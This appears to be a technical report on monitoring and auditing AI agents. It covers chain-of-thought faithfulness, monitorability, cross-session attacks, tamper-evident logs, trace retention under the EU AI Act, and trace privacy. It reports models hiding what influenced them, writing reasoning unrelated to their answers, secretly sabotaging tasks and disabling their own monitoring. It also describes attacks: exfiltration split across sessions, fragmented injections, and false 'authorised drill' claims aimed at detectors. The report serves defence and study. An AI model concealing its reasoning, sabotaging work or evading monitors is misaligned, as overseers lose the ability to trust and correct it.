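One test of whether models disclose what influenced their answers used six kinds of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that, overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the models typically argued for the hinted answer as though they had worked it out themselves. The same paper mentions a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The warning is worth taking seriously partly because a short explanation can omit an influence without stating anything false.

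Both models are long out of date. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a newer test by Young, who found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% in 12 open-weight models. A model's training method affected its faithfulness more than its size did.

The most relevant test for agents is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). Earlier tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema and colleagues gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of what the user would like to hear. These signs came from sources such as emails, Slack messages or browser history. The researchers compared putting them in the user's message with putting identical text in a tool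 result.

Two rates matter here. The first, F, is the share of answers that follow the user's preference. The second, V, is the share of those answers in which the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer. The share of all answers that silently follow the preference is then

U = F × (1 − V).

F was between 43% and 58% for every model in every condition. If F stays at 50% and V drops from 80% to 30%, U rises from 10% to 35%, although the answers are no more biased.

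All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the preference arrived through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or messages than when they received a plain summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two channels by at most 7 points.

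This suggests that an agent's reasoning may not reveal the influence of a malicious ticket, since the ticket arrives through a tool. But a model might well comment more readily on a malicious instruction than on a user's political leanings. Each test also contained only one tool call, which the researchers had written in advance. The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna found more disclosures than Claude Haiku 4.5 did for every model, although both found the same overall pattern.

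Models can also write reasoning that has nothing to do with their answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a user who asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, then answered correctly. In a broader test of such instructions, with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%.

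Anthropic looked for the same problem in Mythos 5.1 by using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences and comparing these with its written reasoning. In some transcripts, the written reasoning went back and forth at length over whether to take a harmful action, while the internal activity suggested that the model had already decided. In others, the internal activity represented the user as having approved an action when the user hadn't. Anthropic chose mostly transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and used an early version of the model, so these cases don't show how common the problem is. The translations may also contain errors.

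### Summaries and missing reasoning

Many customers never get a model's full reasoning. OpenAI has generally offered developers at most a summary of the reasoning from its hosted models, while anyone who runs an open-weight model can keep all of the text. Summarizing can lose further information, and a trace that labels the summary "reasoning" can look complete when it isn't.

Outside testers can face the same restriction. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, had access to Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so for some measurements it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

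Asking the model to explain itself is not a good substitute. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered the question but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts designed to elicit it, while models from other companies never declined. The researchers based their definition of a refusal on GPT-5's replies, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Even when a model complies, it writes its explanation afterward, and that explanation may be no more faithful than the original reasoning.

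Sometimes a model produces little reasoning to return. Astra produces very short or empty reasoning more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so even OpenAI may have little or nothing to read.

### Why monitors still read reasoning

A model's reasoning can help a monitor catch misbehaviour even when it doesn't fully explain each action, as long as it contains a clue often enough. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that reading a model's reasoning would miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, but that developers should invest in it alongside other methods.

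OpenAI's tests of Astra support this. A second model had to answer questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor received either the reasoning, the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI scored it by a measure equal to

share of true cases detected × share of false cases cleared,

so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those with only the actions. This held even though Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's. The largest benefit should come where an action looks innocent by itself. If a model does badly on a test, for example, its actions rarely show whether it was trying to fail.

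The advantage of monitoring a model's reasoning can disappear when the model tries to hide something. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to secretly carry out sabotage alongside a normal coding task. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much worse than those that could read the actions. A monitor that had the full record, and that OpenAI had tuned to miss as little as possible, caught nearly all of the sabotage. Gema and colleagues also found that adding the reasoning did not detectably help GPT-5.6 Luna notice preferences that had arrived through a tool, although it did help the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

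A security team should therefore keep the agent's reasoning if it can get it, but treat the absence of suspicious thoughts as weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. That evidence is likely to get weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models work without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the institute's own tests.

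### Attacks spread over many sessions

Even a perfect trace covers only one request, and an attacker can split an attack across several that could each be part of ordinary work. For example, someone posing as an engineer could ask a company's agent, in separate sessions, which data sources it can reach, what the configuration files look like, and what is in one called database.yml. In later sessions, they could ask the agent to summarise the file, encode the summary and send it to an outside address.

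*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives this example. It also cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers split an intrusion into harmless-looking steps and persuaded the agent that it was doing authorised security testing.

Azarafrooz's benchmark, published in April 2026, contains 26 artificial attacks, each scattered among ordinary sessions. It also has 28 harmless scenarios, half of which imitate the shape of an attack, for instance with a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. Three detectors, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the users' messages:

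- The single-session detector judged each session alone and flagged the scenario if any session looked bad.
- The full-log detector read every session in order in one pass.
- The limited-memory detector read only 50 entries, which a separate ranking program had selected as the most unusual.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote each session that the single-session detector had flagged until the detector no longer flagged it, up to a limit of six attempts. The rewrites had to keep details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names, so the clues connecting the sessions remained.

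| Detector | Original attacks found, of 26 | Rewritten attacks found, of 26 | False alarms, ordinary scenarios, of 14 | False alarms, attack-like scenarios, of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single session | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Limited memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The full log helped much less than one might expect. After the rewriting, the full-log detector found five of the 12 attacks that the single-session detector missed, but it missed six that the single-session detector found. Azarafrooz thinks a few suspicious sessions get lost among many that look authorised. The longest log filled only 15% of the model's input limit, so lack of space was not the reason.

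The full log did reduce false alarms. A detector that judges sessions one at a time has many chances to raise one. The harmless scenarios averaged about 17 sessions each, so a false alarm rate of only 1.4% per session would be enough to flag three of the 14.

Reading all 54 logs once took 2.77 million input tokens. At the $3 per million in the coat example, that would cost about $8.30, or 15 cents per scenario. But a detector meant to stop an attack can't wait for the last session. If it rereads the whole log after each of N equally long sessions, it processes (N + 1)/2 times as many tokens as a single reading, or 10.5 times as many for 20 sessions.

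A real company would also have to decide which sessions belong in the same log. At the benchmark's average of about 2,100 tokens per session, ten thousand sessions a day would total 21 million tokens, or 21 times the model's input limit. A memory of 50 entries avoids this growth, but in the test, on average only the first 44% of the list stayed the same from one check to the next, which limits any discount for cached input.

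These results are tentative. With only 26 attacks, the differences between detectors could be due to chance, as Azarafrooz acknowledges. The paper also gives both 14 and 12 as the number of attacks that had no suspicious session left after the rewriting, and only 12 fits the results. The detectors didn't receive tool calls or results. A full trace would contain the call that sent the encoded file to an outside address, so a detector with access to that trace might do much better.

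Joining sessions also creates a risk. An attacker can split an instruction to the reviewing model into harmless fragments that form a prompt injection only when the sessions are joined. The attacker can also add a final session claiming that everything before it was an authorised drill, which could lead a detector to withdraw a correct alert.

### Agents that share memory and files

An attack can span sessions of different agents. One agent can write to a database, a shared folder or a job queue, and another can read the result the next day. Azarafrooz describes a secret that enters through a configuration file, reappears as plain prose in a weekly digest, and leaves the company attached to a status update. Each agent's trace may be complete, but nothing marks the digest as containing a secret.

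The hardest case in the benchmark was an attack in which several agents coordinated without saying so. The single-session detector caught the original version, but the other two detectors missed it. All three missed the rewritten version.

This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) studies agents that carry out legitimate tasks with eight MCP servers. An agent might read a password through one server and later copy it into a document on another, and neither step looks harmful alone. The researchers planted fake secrets in realistic formats and recorded every tool call, so they could follow the data by searching for the exact strings.

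A company could plant such strings in its own systems. An exact search for them would find verbatim copies but miss a secret that an agent had encoded or paraphrased, as in Azarafrooz's examples. Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe mark files and processes, which can help them follow altered data too, but only on machines where the monitoring software runs, so they would lose track of data that passed through a database at another company.

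Traces also represent shared memory poorly because each span has a single parent. If an agent writes a report from notes that three other agents left in a shared folder, its work has at least three sources. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to several others, so developers can record all three. The links would show which notes the agent opened, but not which it relied on.

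## Integrity, retention and confidentiality of traces

A debugging trace helps a developer improve the next run, so it does little harm if a few spans go missing or a colleague deletes an old session. The developer can usually add instrumentation and run the agent again. An **audit record** is used to settle a question about a past run, such as whether an agent emailed a client's file to a newspaper last March. An auditor has only the records that already exist, and the people involved may not trust each other. An audit record must therefore resist alteration, identify who acted and for whom, and last as long as an investigation or the law requires.

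### Who approved the email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent summarizes and emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this until the firm specifies its policy, the emails and period it means, the records that would confirm or refute the claim, and who writes each record. Zhao's checkable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have granted permission that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash.

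The evidence comes from the agent's log, the log of the authorization server that issues permissions, and the delivery log of the firm's mail gateway. All three logs match for one email. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. For another email, sent to a press address, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from the agent's chat window, and the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim.

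The chat confirmation is weak evidence because the agent's own software wrote it, and it shows only that someone using a certain account confirmed something. In a third case, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so an auditor couldn't tell whether anyone had approved the email. Zhao recommends reporting that question as undecidable and treating the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

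An ordinary trace would not settle such a dispute. LangChain's *LangSmith Observability* shows developers how to attach a user ID to a trace, but the application supplies the ID and nobody else confirms it. Standards for audit records also have gaps. Zhao points out that a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields. These include the action an agent requested but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient.

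### Software that writes its own record

Most agent records come from the harness, the software that runs the agent loop and calls the tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that would let an outsider check the record. The other three kept an append-only log, which the harness also wrote.

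Such a record can be wrong without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for software tasks, accepts one tool call per model reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, model replies were missing from 19 of 28 records of runs with GPT-5.5, though each record looked complete. Agents can also interfere with their own monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them.

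Careful reading is a poor defence against false records. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and altered a copy of each in one place, by removing an entry, adding one or changing one (for instance, turning a failed test into a passed one). They then asked readers whether each copy was genuine:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Genuine records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
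| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues had revised these alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not tell which was altered. Clumsier changes would be easier to notice, but someone with a reason to falsify a record would presumably be careful too.

### A three-entry hash chain

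A **hash chain** makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry's hash depends on its content and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions and chains its log entries this way, using the standard hash function SHA-256 and giving each entry a sequence number.

A much simpler function is enough to show how the chain works. Suppose the shop's agent issues refunds of $40, $900 and $25. Let m be the amount of a refund and let the starting hash be 1. Each new hash is

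h(new) = remainder of (7 × h(previous) + m) divided by 101.

The three hashes are then

- 7 × 1 + 40 = 47, which leaves 47.
- 7 × 47 + 900 = 1,229, which leaves 17.
- 7 × 17 + 25 = 144, which leaves 43.

Suppose somebody wants to hide the $900 refund:

| What happened to the log | Refunds | Stored hashes | Result of recalculating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40, 900, 25 | 47, 17, 43 | Valid |
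| Someone changed 900 to 90 | 40, 90, 25 | 47, 17, 43 | Invalid, since the second hash should be 15 |
| Someone changed 900 to 90 and recalculated the later hashes | 40, 90, 25 | 47, 15, 29 | Valid, but the last hash is no longer 43 |
| Someone deleted the second entry | 40, 25 | 47, 43 | Invalid, since the second hash should be 51 |
| The software never wrote the second entry | 40, 25 | 47, 51 | Valid |

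A person who controls the whole log can recalculate the hash chain after editing an entry. To catch this, the company has to keep a copy of the last hash somewhere that person can't reach. *aiAuthZ* suggests locked storage or a public log. If the company saves the hash once an hour, someone could still rewrite the most recent hour without detection.

The saved hash doesn't help if the software never wrote the $900 entry, because that hash would have been 51 from the start. Sequence numbers don't help either, since the missing refund never received one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that adds blockchain storage to a hash chain, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. The system guarantees the integrity of recorded events, but "not that all events reach the recorder".

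The toy function is far too weak for real use because it has only 101 possible results. For example, changing the $900 refund to $799 would leave every hash the same. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

A digital signature proves only that someone with a particular key signed an entry, so a harness that holds the key can sign a false entry. Storage that lets the harness add entries but not change or delete them protects each entry only once it arrives. Elastic notes that on a Mac, users can edit the log file of their own agent's activity until the collection software sends it. Checking for machines that send no events would not catch a user who removed only one line.

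Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain on a harness that recorded false information. They modified the coding agent aider to leave a model reply out of the record in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

### A second writer

Zhao proves that this weakness is unavoidable for any check that relies only on the agent's own log. Suppose one agent sent two approved emails and logged both, while another sent the same two and an unapproved third but logged only the first two. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only those logs must return the same verdict for both agents. Accepting the claim that every email had approval would be wrong for the second agent, and rejecting it would be wrong for the first. A sound rule must therefore report that the log is not enough to decide.

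An auditor therefore needs a record that the agent's software did not write. Dai and colleagues made such a record at the two points a harness can't avoid, where it calls the model and where it acts on its surroundings. A program then compared this outside record with the harness's own. It counted anything found only in the outside record as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication. On runs with GPT-5.5, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. By the calculation used earlier for Uber's detector, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%. On other records in five formats, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations.

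A company can assemble something similar from tools it may already have, since a gateway records the model traffic and operating-system monitoring records the actions. Zhao's example shows why the second record needs to identify the sender. The firm's mail gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contained only three, even though it passed verification. Perhaps the agent sent the extra email by a route that its software doesn't log, or the software lost the entry, or a person was using the agent's account. A mail gateway that recorded which program sent each email could resolve this.

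How independent the second record needs to be depends on whom the auditor distrusts. A gateway run by the firm's IT staff is a good check on the agent and its developers, but a weaker one on the firm, because management could order changes to both logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even if a log only allows additions, outsiders still have to trust the organization when it runs both the agent and the log. A customer in a serious dispute would want evidence from outside the firm, such as from the recipient's mail provider.

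### How long records last

LangChain keeps traces on its hosted LangSmith service for 180 days, then permanently deletes them except for limited metadata kept for usage statistics. Customers can also delete traces earlier, which is convenient for developers but can leave auditors without the records they need. Li and colleagues report that Uber keeps its agent telemetry for 13 months for security purposes.

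The European Union's AI Act sets minimum requirements for logging and log retention in high-risk AI systems. Zhao quotes Article 12, which requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

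LangSmith's 180-day retention falls just short of the six-month minimum, because six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. A company using hosted traces as its legally required logs would have to export them before LangSmith deleted them.

| Record or rule | Period |
| --- | --- |
| Elastic's tool-call logs, local copies on staff computers | 30 days |
| LangSmith's hosted traces | 180 days |
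| AI Act's minimum for logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| Uber's agent telemetry | 13 months |
| EU AI Office's power to penalize an infringement | Five years |

Most agents in the examples so far would not be covered. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make up one group of high-risk systems. The law firm DLA Piper summarizes the areas as including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count, but one that answers questions about returning a coat would not. The other group is AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

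None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation did not change the three logging articles, although the European Commission may relax Articles 12 and 19 for products whose existing safety rules give equal protection.

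Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt, but developers change agents so often that the exemption may not last long. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Act is much vaguer about what logs must contain than about how long they must be kept. Article 12(2) requires logs to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and support the deployer's monitoring in use. It prescribes no format. Article 12(3) lists required fields only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such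 list for a recruitment agent, so its provider must decide whether to log prompts and tool arguments. Standards bodies are working on more detailed guidance. According to Zhao, an international logging standard had reached its final draft by September 2026 and a European one was awaiting approval.

Six months may also be too short for an investigation. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, has up to five years after an infringement, or after the end of a continuing one, to impose penalties. It can order the companies it supervises to retain all the data it needs, but the order can't recover logs they have already deleted. A company expecting a dispute should therefore keep selected records for longer than the minimum, although this conflicts with the reasons for deleting them.

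### Secrets and personal data

Traces collect sensitive information from everything an agent accesses. Wong and Chen warn that traces can contain prompts, source code, file contents and login credentials. A customer database usually restricts which staff may read which records, but a trace can expose a customer's address, an internal document and an access token together to every developer who debugs the agent.

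Each model call's input repeats the earlier steps, so a trace can hold many copies of the same secret. In the ticket example, suppose the model copies the SSH key into the curl command. The key then appears in the output of cat, the input and output of the next model call, the arguments of the curl call, and twice in the input of the final model call, which contains both earlier steps. Removing the key from the trace requires finding all six copies.

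LangSmith offers anonymizers, which replace text that fits a pattern before it leaves the developer's program. The pattern LangChain gives for US Social Security numbers matches nine digits, with or without hyphens in the usual places. It would also remove a nine-digit order number, and it would miss a Social Security number written with spaces. Redaction software can also fail. Vulners' *CVE-2026-41182 LangSmith SDK* describes a flaw in older versions of LangSmith's libraries: the setting that hides outputs did not apply to text that the model delivered piece by piece.

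Even when redaction works, it can remove information that developers need. If the shop had removed the delivery address from the trace of the coat request, a developer could not tell whether the model had ignored the Irish address or never received it. Removing the name and street but keeping the country would avoid this problem. For secrets, the software can replace each value with a consistent label, so an investigator could follow "secret 7" from the file to the upload without reading the key. A plain hash is a poor label for a Social Security number, because a computer can quickly hash all one billion nine-digit numbers and find the match.

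Deleting content can also conflict with keeping an audit record intact, because removing an entry breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each hash from a digest of the content instead of the stored content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the digest and the decision to allow or refuse the action. An auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that the system allowed a tool call on a certain date, but can't read what the call contained. The remaining record is therefore more useful for checking what was permitted than for finding out why an agent misbehaved.

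LangSmith keeps datasets indefinitely, even after it deletes the traces they came from. A developer who turns a customer's failed request into a regression test may therefore keep that customer's details for years. The company would have to search its datasets as well as its traces if the customer asked it to erase the data.

### Recording what staff do

Elastic leaves prompts and file contents out of its Cursor logs. This sharply reduces the private material in the logs, though a command can still contain a password. Leaving them out also makes attacks harder to detect, as Zavrak's tests showed.

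Even without prompts, the logs show in detail how each engineer works. Elastic compares them to records of the websites people look up, which are useful in aggregate but sensitive when tied to one person. It hides the fields from most of its security staff and gives full access only to the small team that runs the collection. Before the rollout, it published an internal page explaining what it would collect, who could search it and why. Elastic reports that employees asked about unusual cases but didn't object to the idea, though they may not have felt free to object to their employer's security policy.

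Uber also collects prompts and model reasoning. These give investigators far more context but reveal much more about employees. For example, a prompt might show that an engineer asked a coding agent for help with a letter to a doctor. Li and colleagues report that Uber removes secrets where possible, limits access to security personnel, and encrypts the data in transit, and that legal and privacy staff reviewed the system before deployment.

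Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 restates that EU data-protection rules apply to personal data handled under the AI Act. Those rules require a specific purpose and a legal basis for collecting personal data, and they forbid keeping more of it, or keeping it longer, than that purpose needs. A company that collects commands to investigate attacks can't simply reuse them to rank its engineers. If it used an AI system to do the ranking, that system might count as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act includes software that evaluates workers' performance.

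### Tracing platforms as targets

A platform that stores many companies' traces is an attractive target for attackers. Miggo Security, which sells application security, found a flaw in LangSmith that could let an attacker take over a user's account if the user visited a malicious website while logged in. The attacker could then read the standing instructions developers had written for their agents. They could also read tool inputs and outputs, which might include customer records, database queries and source code.

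Miggo reported the flaw to LangChain on 1 December 2025. Later that month, LangChain fixed its hosted service, which required no action from users, and released a patch that customers who host LangSmith themselves had to install. LangChain said in its January advisory that it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The CVE Program added the flaw to its public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in March as *CVE-2026-25750* (2026).

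An intruder could also delete projects, so the flaw threatened the integrity of traces as well as their confidentiality. If a company used LangSmith as its only audit record, an attacker could have deleted the evidence of the attack.

The software that sends traces can also introduce risk. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-59152*, a notice from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, describes a flaw in LangSmith's libraries before version 0.8.18. Under certain conditions, an outsider could make a server that used the tracing component attach one of the server's files to a trace. Anyone with permission to read the traces, such as a contractor with limited access, could then open the file. Companies should update tracing libraries as promptly as any other software that handles outside requests, and restrict access to traces more tightly than may seem necessary.

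### Hostile text in the trace

An attacker can interfere with the analysis of a trace without breaking into the platform. Traces contain web pages, emails and tickets written by outsiders, and LLM judges read this text. An outsider can therefore write a prompt injection aimed at the judge instead of the agent. For instance, a false statement that the activity is harmless may lead the judge to clear a malicious session.

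One result from Dai and colleagues shows how easily false text can pass into a summary, although they did not test hostile instructions. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. It flagged all 14 records when asked directly whether each was faithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest records. A judge that only summarizes a trace may therefore repeat a falsehood that it would have questioned if asked whether the trace was faithful.

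The possible damage depends on what the reviewing model can do. A judge that only returns a score might miss an attack, while a misled LangSmith Engine could draft a harmful code change. The developer's review of that change is therefore an important safeguard.

Li and colleagues list attempts to influence ADR's models among the risks to their system. They keep its models and prompts at fixed versions, and rerun both benchmarks before changing a model or prompt. Rerunning the benchmarks should catch an update that makes the detector easier to fool, but not a trick the benchmarks don't include. Companies can limit the risk further by giving the reviewing model only the tools and passwords it needs, and by running code checks alongside it, since instructions in a ticket can't change a fixed rule.
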